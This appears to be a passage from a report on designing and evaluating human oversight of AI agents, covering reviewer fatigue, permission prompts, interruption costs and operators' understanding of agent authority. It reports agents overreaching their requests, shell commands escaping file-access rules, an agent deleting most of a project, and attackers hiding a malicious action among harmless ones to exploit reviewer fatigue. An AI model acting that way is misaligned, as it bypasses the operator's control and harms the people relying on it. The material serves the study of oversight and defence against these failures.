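If each extra message makes the operator less reliable, asking more often may, past some point, make the system more dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) analyzes this possibility for a coding agent with a guard, software that either allows each action or escalates it to a human reviewer.

Turan's reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with every further review until it reaches 20%:

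reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan simulated a guard that gives each of 125 actions a risk score and escalates a growing share of them to a reviewer, starting with the riskiest. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th and one in five from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
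|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks at an intermediate escalation rate, because the guard lets dangerous actions through if it escalates too little, and a tired reviewer approves them if it escalates too much. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attack did not begin to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

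Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind these results rather than measuring it on people, and describes the peak as a consequence of the model. Testers in Anthropic's trial also caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but they missed most of them even when fresh, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100%. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, although Mackworth's observers did after a break.

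The peak also appears only if the guard can rank actions by risk. If its scores were random, escalating one more action would never reduce the expected number of catches in this model, because even the most tired reviewer still catches 20%. Escalating more does harm only when the extra actions are mostly safe and leave the reviewer with less attention for the dangerous ones.

Turan measured how well a language model scored the 125 actions, many of which were deliberately difficult. The model did so badly that, to catch every dangerous action, the guard had to escalate nearly every safe one as well. Turan also measured how far three reviewers agreed about what is risky. The reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because no people took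 part, the figure is at best a rough guide to human disagreement.

The 64–72% range does not show how often a real agent should ask. In Turan's set, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval, because the set was meant to be hard. If 2 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, escalating 64% of them all would mean 640 requests. The method still applies to real deployments. An evaluator could measure how reliability changes with the number of reviews, replace the assumed curve with the measured one, and look for the peak at the deployment's own base rate.

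### Predicting when users want to step in

Another approach is for the agent to ask when the user would probably have intervened anyway. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes CowCorpus, a dataset that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Duke University collected for this purpose. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, with an agent that operates a web browser. They could pause the agent, act themselves and hand control back.

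Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Hands-on users intervened often and took many of the steps themselves. Collaborative users made short corrections and then returned control to the agent. Takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. A single threshold for when the agent should notify or ask is therefore likely to annoy some people and leave others uninformed.

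The researchers then trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points (written as "%" in the paper), from a starting point below 25%. The best trained model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention.

Accuracy is misleading here because users intervened at only about one step in seven. The trained model's F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, is 0.302, compared with 0.257 for a rule that asks at every step. The published scores imply that the model predicted 16 interventions across 251 test steps and was right about 8 of them, a precision of 50%. It missed 29 of the 37 interventions that happened, so its hit rate was 22%. An agent that used these predictions to decide when to ask would seldom interrupt users unnecessarily,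 but it would be a weak safeguard.

In a follow-up, 16 people used an agent that asked only when the model predicted they would step in. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than earlier participants' ratings of the original agent. Only four people had used both agents, and nobody compared the two side by side. The questionnaire covered topics like effort and sense of control, but not whether users caught more errors.

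A more serious problem for safety is that Guo and colleagues' model learns when people do intervene, which can differ from when they should. People step in because of an awkward menu or an unstated preference, and they often miss faults that produce no visible error, so a model trained on their behaviour won't learn to warn about those faults. The researchers had to exclude hands-off users from training because their data contained no interventions, though these users may be the ones who most need a warning. Such predictions are suited to deciding when to ask about preferences, but a separate detector should decide when to warn about danger.

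### The objection about rare disasters

The argument for fewer notifications relies on average outcomes, but a single disaster can outweigh years of saved attention. Raising the threshold for notifying operators lets more dangerous actions through without a notification. These may include the worst ones, because there are few past disasters to train a detector on. Operators may not discover the missed actions for a long time, since they were never notified of them.

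Some evidence supports the objection. The aviation study *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that systems that tended to miss events hurt performance, and concluded that some extra false alarms are justified. A ratio of four false alarms to one miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. The oxygen trial raises a similar worry. Over 98 days, 11 of the 14 episodes of high oxygen lasting three minutes or more came under the loose limits, but 14 episodes are too few to show whether the loose limits caused them.

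One reply is to set the threshold by severity. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, H the harm it would do, a the chance that the operator acts correctly and c the cost of the interruption. A notification is worthwhile on average if

p × H × a > c

Suppose an interruption costs £2 and the operator acts correctly half the time. A notification is then justified if the probability of losing £10,000 is above 0.04%, or if the probability of losing £40 is above 10%. The cost c should include the attention that the message takes away from later ones. Severe warnings need to look or sound different from minor ones, as the nurses' quick response to lethal heart rhythms suggests. Where nobody can check whether an alarm is correct, Manzey and colleagues recommend alarms that indicate how likely the danger is.

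A detector may score an action as safe even when its harm cannot be undone, so even a low threshold can miss it. The other reply is therefore to require approval for every irreversible action, whatever its score. Manzey and colleagues propose a similar rule for power plants and aircraft, where misses do far more harm than false alarms. Under their rule, operators would have binding orders to respond to every alarm instead of judging each one, just as pilots already have for collision warnings.

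Mandatory approval ensures that the operator is asked about listed actions even when the detector would miss them, but the operator may still approve them without reading. It therefore works best with a short list. Suppose 5 of the agent's 1,000 daily actions are irreversible, and one of the two dangerous actions is among them. Asking about all five gives a precision of 20%, and the detector with the 0.2% false-alarm rate adds about three notifications from the other 995 actions. If the designer defines "irreversible" so loosely that the list covers 100 actions, the operator gets 100 requests a day, still with only one dangerous action among them, and precision falls to 1%.

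## Measuring what interruptions and mode changes cost the operator

Whether a notification is worth sending depends partly on the cost of the interruption. The £2 used for this cost in the earlier example was a guess. To replace it with a measurement, an evaluator has to record how much of the operator's time each request takes, including time lost after the operator has answered. The evaluator has to measure workload and fatigue separately.

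### The parts of interruption burden

| Part | How to record it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of interruptions | Count requests, notifications and forced mode changes in the agent's log | Ten requests in a row may break the operator's concentration only once |
| Time to answer | Log when a request appears, when the operator opens it and when they answer | A request left overnight looks like a 12-hour interruption |
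| Resumption lag | Time from the end of the interruption to the operator's first action in the earlier task | The first action may be a stray click |
| Errors after resuming | Compare steps skipped, repeated or done wrongly just after interruptions with those at other times | Errors are rare, so a short test may contain none |
| Workload | Use a questionnaire, or time reactions to a second, simple task | People can misjudge their own effort |
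| Fatigue | Repeat the other measures through the day | The afternoon's work may simply be harder |

Time to answer consists of the time before the operator opens the request and the time the operator then spends answering it. During the first part, the agent may be waiting, but the operator is busy with something else. Only the second part takes up the operator's time. If an operator leaves a request for an hour and then answers it in 8 seconds, the agent has lost an hour and the operator has lost 8 seconds.

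Errors matter even when the delay is short. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, note that accident investigators have partly blamed several plane crashes on interruptions to the pilots' preflight checklists, and cite experiments in which people made more errors after an interruption. If an operator stops halfway through a list of invoices to answer an agent, an evaluator could check whether the operator later skips an invoice or pays one twice.

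### How long it takes to resume a task

Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured resumption lag, the time people take to make their first move after an interruption. For an hour, 96 students played a planning game in which they supplied tanks with fuel and ammunition. The computer interrupted them 30 times with a radar task lasting 30 to 45 seconds. Their resumption lag averaged 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds between moves normally, so each interruption added an average of 1.9 seconds.

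Over the hour this adds up to 57 seconds, or less than 2% of the session, which is easy to miss when measuring the whole session. The players' total scores varied too much to show any clear effect. People may also compensate by working faster between interruptions, so that they finish on time but with more effort. An evaluator who compares only the amount of work done in a day could wrongly conclude that interruptions do no harm.

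The students also had a warning of 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before each interruption. Half could still see the game during the warning, while the others saw a blank screen. With an 8-second warning, those who could see the game resumed faster. Seeing the game made no difference with 2 or 4 seconds, and the result at 6 seconds was borderline. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people use the time to memorise where they were, though judging by the averages, a long blank screen may have slowed one group more than the visible game helped the other. Either way, a request that covers the operator's work without warning is poor design if the agent can wait a few seconds.

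Longer interruptions make resuming a task harder, at least at first. Monk and colleagues interrupted people who were programming a video recorder, and found that resumption lag grew as interruptions became longer (up to a minute) and more demanding. Their explanation is that people's memory of what they were about to do fades quickly and then levels off, but that an undemanding interruption lets them keep rehearsing it. The levelling off may be why an earlier experiment found no difference between interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, though its coarser measures could also have hidden a difference.

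These lags come from laboratory tasks with interruptions of a minute or less. Someone drafting a contract may need minutes to recover their train of thought, so the evaluator should measure resumption lag on the operator's real work. The evaluator should then subtract the usual gap between actions before adding the lag to the total, since the operator would have paused for that long anyway.

### Measuring workload

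The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate it on six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking it took
- physical demand: how much bodily effort it took
- temporal demand: how rushed they felt
- performance: how well they think they did
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt

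In the original method, people also compare the scales in pairs to show which contributed most to their workload, and the overall score is a weighted average. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average.

Averaging workload scores can hide the effect an evaluator is looking for. If a new design raises mental demand by 20 points and lowers frustration by 20, the plain average stays the same. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's plan, found a significant difference between the designs in mental load but not in average load. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) recommends analysing each scale separately.

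Ratings can also miss a change in workload altogether. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six short pieces of Java code, three of them with help from the Gemini chatbot. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds, and the student pressed a button on one finger as soon as they felt it. This is a detection-response task, which researchers developed largely to study distracted driving. The more mental capacity the main task uses, the slower people respond.

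The students' reactions were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, but their NASA-TLX ratings did not change. Reactions were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when the chatbot was no longer available. The students understood the code about equally well with or without the chatbot, but most quiz scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

In scoring such a task, the evaluator discards responses faster than 100 milliseconds as accidental and counts those slower than 2,500 milliseconds as misses. White and colleagues also excluded periods when students were typing, because it is hard to type and press the button at once. Including those periods would have raised the difference to 13.5%. The same correction is necessary when measuring an operator who types instructions to an agent. The method suits a test session better than live work, where a vibration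 every few seconds would itself be an interruption.

Body signals are harder to interpret. The biometric study found that a pattern of brain activity linked to mental effort was weaker when people coded with AI, which seems to contradict the slower reactions. Both results could be right if people engage less deeply with the code but spend effort managing the chatbot, though neither study tested this.

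### Verification fatigue

Checking an AI's work is itself tiring. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software practitioners said they did extra checking because they would have to answer for the result. One said of reviewing it, "line by line, I'm accountable for it". *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) also includes the effort of asking again when the first result is unusable, since each round requires another switch of attention.

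Guangrui Fan and colleagues tried to measure this in an experiment presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* (2026), a review of their paper, 60 people did three Python tasks. The experiment compared working without AI to using three versions of an assistant: suggestions inside the code, a chat window, and a structured form for requests. All three versions used the same language model, so differences between them came from the interface.

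Fan and colleagues measured verification load with an index of five signs of checking and repair: failures, time until the code first compiled, amount of code rewritten, pauses, and switches between activities. The assistants reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness. But stress and fatigue rose over successive tasks, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise. A single rating after the first task would have recorded the benefits but missed this rise. CHI 2026 map gives no effect sizes, and most of the study took place in a single session, so it cannot show how tired people would be after weeks of this work.

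A high verification load can reflect useful checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people typed less on tasks where they caught the agent's silent defect, presumably because they were reading. An index that counts pauses as a burden would give those tasks a worse score. The evaluator should therefore report verification load alongside the operator's hit rate on seeded faults. If the load falls and the hit rate holds, the design has removed wasted effort, but if both fall, people may just have stopped checking.

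People also get tired without an agent, so the evaluator can compare how much fatigue rises from morning to evening on days with the agent and on comparable days without it. If fatigue ratings on a 10-point scale rise by 4 points with the agent and by 3 without it, 1 point is attributable to the agent.

### Three permission designs compared

Reducing the number of requests may save less time than expected, and it may weaken protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for what they had asked. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request.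 They included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

Each person used one of three designs:

- Approval of every action: 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Model review: a language model let 8 actions through and referred 10, including all 7 overreach actions, to the 44 people in this group.
- The user's own rules: 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

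| | Approval of every action | Model review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total intervention time, including set-up | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

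The rules cut prompts by 39% but total time by only 9%. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds added. Writing the four rules took about 31 seconds per person, judging by the published totals. Each remaining prompt also took about 9 seconds, compared with 8 when people approved everything and 12 with model review.

The likely reason is that both designs removed mostly easy decisions. At the original 8 seconds per prompt, model review's 10 prompts would have taken about 80 seconds, but people took 120. Evaluators who estimate the benefit of a new design from the number of prompts it removes will tend to overestimate the benefit.

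The rules protected people less mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, automatic rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to prompts. People approved 133 of these. If they had approved each action at the same rate as the group that saw every prompt, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than that group did.

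It is less clear why they approved so much. The strictest people may have chosen "never" and so not received the prompts, leaving more lenient people to answer them. But that can't fully explain it, because even if every action that didn't reach a prompt is counted as a refusal, the group approved 54% of all overreach actions, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. People also changed their minds. They approved 24 of the 56 prompted overreach actions that matched examples they had answered "never" to before the simulated day.

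Private information is the clearest case of a missed opportunity. Every action in the study that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants could not know this when they wrote the rule, and Yan suggests that products show people examples of the actions an "ask" rule would send back to them.

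People in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings of effort did not differ reliably. A satisfaction survey would not have shown that one design allowed far more overreach.

The study is a limited measure of safety. No real money or data was at stake, the session took about 11 minutes, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant offered to add. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. The result was similar without them, with 25.0 points less overreach blocked under rules than under approval of every action. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show that writing rules itself makes people more lenient.

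### A daily total for one operator

Yan's participants had nothing else to do, so the study measured set-up and answering but not the cost of returning to other work. A fuller total for one day is:

burden = set-up + prompts × time to answer + breaks in concentration × extra resumption time + time spent repairing errors

Suppose an operator spends an eight-hour day writing reports while an agent takes 180 actions, ten times as many as in Yan's study. The table scales up the study's prompt counts and answering times. The other figures are invented: the operator takes 10 extra seconds to resume the report after each prompt, one prompt in 50 leads to a mistake that takes 3 minutes to repair, and writing a realistic set of rules takes 10 minutes.

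| | Approval of every action | Model review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 180 | 100 | 109 |
| Set-up | 0 min | 0 min | 10 min |
| Answering | 24 min | 20 min | 16 min |
| Resuming the report | 30 min | 17 min | 18 min |
| Repairing errors | 11 min | 6 min | 7 min |
| Total | 65 min | 43 min | 51 min |

When the operator approves everything, answering takes only a little more than a third of the total time. On the second day the rules need no set-up, so the total with rules falls to 41 minutes, slightly less than with model review. That advantage disappears if the operator spends more than about two minutes a day revising the rules.

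Grouping requests can save more time than removing some of them. If the 180 prompts arrive in 45 groups of four, they break the operator's concentration only 45 times, and the total falls from 65 minutes to about 34. But the agent has to wait for each group to fill, and people may approve all four requests after reading only the first.

If the operator's time costs £60 an hour, the ungrouped prompts cost about 36p each, well below the earlier guess of £2. If only time mattered, notifying the operator about smaller risks would be worthwhile. But this estimate leaves out workload, fatigue and the attention that each prompt takes from later ones. The evaluator should report these separately because they don't convert neatly into minutes.

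### Short waits while the agent works

An agent can take up its operator's attention without sending any requests. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied the minute or two in which people wait for an agent to finish a step. They first interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes but felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, which could absorb them for longer than they intended.

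Sixteen other people then made short videos or simple web apps with an agent. For one of their two tasks, they had Sidecar, a side chat that could answer questions about the agent's work and point out decisions the agent had made. A typical wait lasted 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. People left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it. They spent 35% of their waiting time on other tabs without it and 13% with it.

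Sidecar lowered the median rating for fragmented attention from 6 to 3 on a 7-point scale, but mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. People enjoyed thinking about their project, but they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Several noticed an unwanted decision early enough to intervene, though many watched Sidecar instead of the agent's code. Pu and colleagues planted no faults, so we can't tell whether people got better at overseeing the agent.

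The experiment also shows that resumption lag does not capture the checking people do while an agent runs. In the laboratory, people leave one task, finish another and come back. Someone who leaves a running agent has to keep checking whether it has finished, stalled or asked a question, so they are monitoring two things at once. One participant described this as "your vigilance is everywhere". An evaluator should record these checks, for example by counting how often the operator opens the agent's window and leaves without doing anything.

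### What a change of mode costs

When an agent's mode changes, the operator's job changes too. Someone who has been watching the agent may have to approve its actions or take over the task. The simplest burden is the effort of finding the setting, choosing a mode and checking that the change has taken effect, which an evaluator can time directly.

Rebuilding an understanding of the situation usually takes longer. In the experiments on resumption lag, the game paused during interruptions, but an agent keeps working while its operator is away. The levelling-off that Monk and colleagues describe therefore applies to the operator's memory, not to the amount of new work to review. After an hour away, the operator may have an hour of the agent's actions to understand.

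People may also find it hard to change how they are thinking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from psychological research that people settle into quick, automatic judgements when decisions are routine and don't easily switch to careful reasoning partway through a task. An operator who has just approved 40 harmless requests is poorly prepared to take over a complicated repair.

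In adaptive automation, software changes the mode by itself according to the operator's workload or performance. The effects of these changes add up, even if each change is sensible on its own. If speed and weaving take 10 seconds to settle after each takeover, as in some driving studies, a driver who regains control once a minute drives unsteadily for a sixth of the time. The problem may be worse for people supervising AI agents. People in one study of agent records needed about four minutes to catch an error in a finished task, so an operator who gets control for five minutes at a time could spend most of that time catching up.

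A badly tuned system can also switch back and forth between modes. For example, it may give routine decisions to the agent whenever the operator is overloaded, then hand them back when the operator's workload falls, which overloads the operator again. Designers can prevent this by setting a lower workload threshold for handing work back than for taking it away, and a minimum time in each mode.

### Testing long and short periods of control

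When the operator takes control for longer periods, there are fewer transfers, but the operator is also away for longer between them and loses track of the agent's work. An evaluator can test which effect matters more by varying the length of each period while keeping the total time in control the same. For example, each operator could process refund requests in two one-hour sessions and be in control for 30 minutes of each. One session would have three 10-minute periods of control and the other fifteen 2-minute periods, with the agent working in between. Half the operators would do the session with the longer periods first, so that practice doesn't favour either arrangement.

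If operators take 20 seconds to start working after each transfer, they lose 1 minute in the session with long periods and 5 minutes in the session with short periods. The evaluator should measure this lag, errors in the first minute of control, and the score on each NASA-TLX scale. The test should also pause in three randomly chosen periods per session so that the operator can say what the agent did last and which cases it left unfinished. Pausing after every transfer would interrupt operators five times as often in the session with short periods as in the session with long ones.

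A 2-minute period has no equivalent of the ninth minute of a 10-minute one, so the evaluator can time seeded faults by the agent's turn instead. Some can go in the agent's work just before a transfer and others in the middle of its turn, with the same number of each in both sessions. A third session in which operators choose when to switch would also be useful. Altmann and Trafton note that interruptions tend to be more disruptive when the system controls their timing, and a user interviewed by Pu and colleagues found it easier to change tasks when it was their own idea.

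A small study can detect only a large difference. White and colleagues calculated that with 20 participants they had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.66, which is an average difference between conditions of 0.66 times the standard deviation of the individual participants' differences. Detecting a difference half as large would take nearly four times as many people.

### Alarm limits in process plants

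Chemical plants and refineries have guidelines for how many alarms one control-room operator can handle. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, rates the long-term average in normal operation:

| Average alarm rate | EEMUA 191's assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
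| One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard, uses similar targets. About one alarm every 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. To limit bursts, it also recommends that fewer than 1% of 10-minute periods contain more than 10 alarms.

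By these standards, all three designs in the daily example produce too many prompts. Requiring approval for every action produces 3.8 prompts every 10 minutes over an eight-hour day, and the other two designs produce just over 2. In Yan's study, the people who approved every action answered 18 prompts in about 11 minutes. That would count as a burst in a control room, although they had no other work to do.

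The limits can't be applied directly to agents, because an alarm and a permission prompt may take very different amounts of time. If a plant alarm takes 5 minutes to diagnose and act on, one every 10 minutes takes up half the operator's time. A prompt that takes 8 seconds to answer and another 10 to recover from takes up only 3% at the same rate. But if the operator has to read an agent's log for 4 minutes before answering, two requests every 10 minutes take up 80%. The evaluator should therefore multiply the request rate by the measured time per request before deciding whether the workload is manageable.

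The rule about bursts carries over more easily. A hundred prompts spread evenly over eight hours come to about two every 10 minutes, but a hundred in one hour come to about 17. The daily average is the same in both cases, so the evaluator should count prompts in 10-minute periods and test the operator's hit rate during the busiest ones.

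## Testing whether operators know what the agent may do

An operator who expects an agent to ask before deleting anything has little reason to watch for deletions. If the agent can delete files without asking, the operator may not look until the files are gone. Faster responses and fewer interruptions do not correct this mistake, so an evaluator has to find out what operators believe the agent may do and compare that with what the software allows.

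### Request, policy, software and belief

Four things are easy to confuse:

- The request is what the operator asked the agent to do.
- The policy is what the organisation's rules permit.
- The enforced limits are what the software lets the agent do alone, what it makes the agent ask about and what it blocks.
- The operator's belief is what the operator thinks those limits are.

Suppose an operator asks a company's agent to pay this week's supplier invoices. Company policy requires a manager's approval for any payment above £1,000, and the operator believes the software enforces that limit. But someone configured the payment tool to require approval only above £5,000. If the agent pays a £3,000 invoice without approval, it follows the operator's request and stays within the limit the tool enforces, but it breaks company policy and surprises the operator.

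An authority surprise is a mismatch between what the operator believes the agent can do and what the software lets it do. If the software's settings don't match the policy instead, somebody has to correct them, and training the operator won't help. If the agent does more than it was asked, the operator may still have understood its authority. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. That person might have passed a test of what the agent could do without expecting it to change the other projects.

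An authority surprise is dangerous when the agent acts alone but the operator expected it to ask or to be unable to act. It is obstructive when the agent stops to ask or cannot continue but the operator expected it to act. For example, someone who leaves an agent to work overnight may find in the morning that it has been waiting for an answer since the previous evening.

Obstructive surprises can also lead to dangerous ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In one report, a user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

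### How to run the test

1. List the agent's possible actions by consequence. The evaluator can start from the list used to find each action's point of no return, and include every irreversible action. Each item should describe a specific effect, such as "permanently delete last month's customer records", because "use the database tool" could mean almost anything. If the agent can produce the same effect in two ways, both belong on the list. In 77 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that shell commands escaped rules that applied only to the agent's built-in tools. An agent that could not read a file with its reading tool, for example, could print the contents with a command instead.
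2. Ask the operator to predict what will happen. For each item, the operator chooses "acts alone", "asks", "cannot" or "don't know", first from memory and then with the settings open. Some operators remember little but can find the answer in ten seconds, which may be good enough for an action that gives them time to look.
3. Find out what the agent can really do. The evaluator should try each action in a copy of the system with the same configuration, since a setting may not work as its label suggests. If a second model reviews the agent's actions, its decision may vary, so each action needs several attempts. Even if the agent asks ten times out of ten, it could still be acting without asking up to 26% of the time (the upper limit with 95% confidence).
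4. Compare the predictions with the results, and record dangerous and obstructive surprises separately.
5. Repeat the test after a change of mode, after adding a new tool and after a long session. The evaluator should use new items of similar difficulty and keep the answers back until the end, or the operator will simply remember them.

Each repetition is meant to catch a different mistake. After a mode change, operators may answer as though the old mode were still on. A new tool may have its own rules, or none. At the time of Zhong and colleagues' study, the built-in tools of Codex, OpenCode and Cursor could write to any file in the project without asking, while those of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot asked first. Someone who switched products could easily carry over the wrong expectation.

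During a long session, an operator may change the agent's authority and later forget having done so. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt in which Codex asked to run a script that edited one file and offered to stop asking about that editing command. A user who accepted while thinking about that file could be surprised an hour later when the agent edited another without asking. Instructions can also drop out of the agent's context, as happened with the OpenClaw inbox, and the operator may still be relying on one of them as a limit.

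### Scoring the answers

In an invented example, an operator answers 20 items. The table compares the predictions with what the agent did.

| Operator's prediction | Agent acted alone | Agent asked | Agent could not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cannot | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The operator got 14 of the 20 items right (70%), with 4 dangerous surprises and 2 obstructive ones. The dangerous surprises are 20% of all items, but they are possible only on the 8 items where the agent acts without asking, so the operator was wrong on half of those.

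If the operator had predicted "cannot" and the agent had asked for approval, the mistake would have been less serious, because the operator could still refuse. This kind of mistake deserves a separate count, since an operator who thought the action was impossible may not be ready to judge it.

Some of the right answers may be luck. If the operator knew k answers and guessed the rest at random from the three main options, the expected number right would be

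k + (20 − k) / 3

This equals 14 when k is 11, so the operator probably knew about 11 answers and guessed 3 more correctly. The "don't know" option reduces guessing, as long as it doesn't lose operators more marks than a wrong answer. Operators who know they are unsure can check what the agent may do, but those who are confidently wrong have no reason to.

The evaluator should not judge operators on dangerous surprises alone. An operator who knew nothing about the agent could avoid them all by answering "acts alone" to every question, which would give 8 correct answers and 12 obstructive surprises. Answering "asks" every time would give 7 correct answers but 8 dangerous surprises.

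A plain count also treats all surprises as equally serious. The evaluator could give actions a weight of 1 if somebody can undo them in a minute, 10 if undoing them takes a day and 100 if they are irreversible. If three of the operator's dangerous surprises have a weight of 1 and the fourth a weight of 10, the total is 13. Another operator might get 19 items right but score 100 by wrongly believing that the agent asks before permanently deleting customer records. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the report should also list the surprises. A simpler rule is to fail anyone who has a dangerous surprise about an irreversible action. The list of such actions should be short enough to test them all.

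### Checking what operators do

A quiz shows what operators can say about the agent when somebody asks. It does not show whether they would think of it at work. The evaluator can check this by giving them tasks in a copy of the system:

- Tell the operator to leave the room for ten minutes while the agent works. An operator who knows that the agent can send messages without asking should pause it or change its mode first.
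- Ask the operator to make sure that the agent cannot send email for the next hour, then test whether it can.
- Have the agent begin a task that leads to an action it can take alone, and see whether the operator checks beforehand or waits for a question that never comes.

The second task matters because people can know what an agent is able to do without knowing how to prevent it. Airline training managers made a similar complaint to Woods and Sarter, saying that pilots had to learn how the automation works and, above all, how to operate it in different situations.

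An operator may also know what every mode does but lose track of which one is on. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT; Endsley, 1995), the pause-and-question method also used to judge takeovers, can detect this. The evaluator pauses the test at unpredictable moments, hides the displays and asks the operator which mode the agent is in, what it could do now without asking permission, and whether it will ask before its next step. The evaluator then checks the answers against the agent's log and settings.

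SAGAT tests memory, so operators who would normally glance at the mode indicator lose marks for not remembering the mode. Evaluators can check whether this matters by asking again with the display visible and timing the answer. The questions also reveal what the evaluator is interested in, so operators may watch the mode indicator more closely after the first pause. The first answers are therefore the most realistic, which is a reason to test many operators with a few pauses each. SAGAT should be used in a test system, because pausing a live agent would delay its work and give the operator time to think. Like a quiz, it does not show how operators would act on what they know.

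### What pilots knew about their autopilots

The best evidence that people misunderstand a machine's authority comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route and sometimes changes mode by itself. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply.

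The questionnaire also asked for examples, and 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilot had not commanded. For instance, a pilot can set the system to climb at a fixed rate, but if the climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system switches to another mode. The rate of climb can then change sharply without further input from the pilot.

Sarter and Woods next tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around problems that pilots had reported in the earlier work. They asked most of their questions during quiet parts of the flight, without stopping the simulation. This method avoids SAGAT's interruptions but cannot show what pilots know when they are busy.

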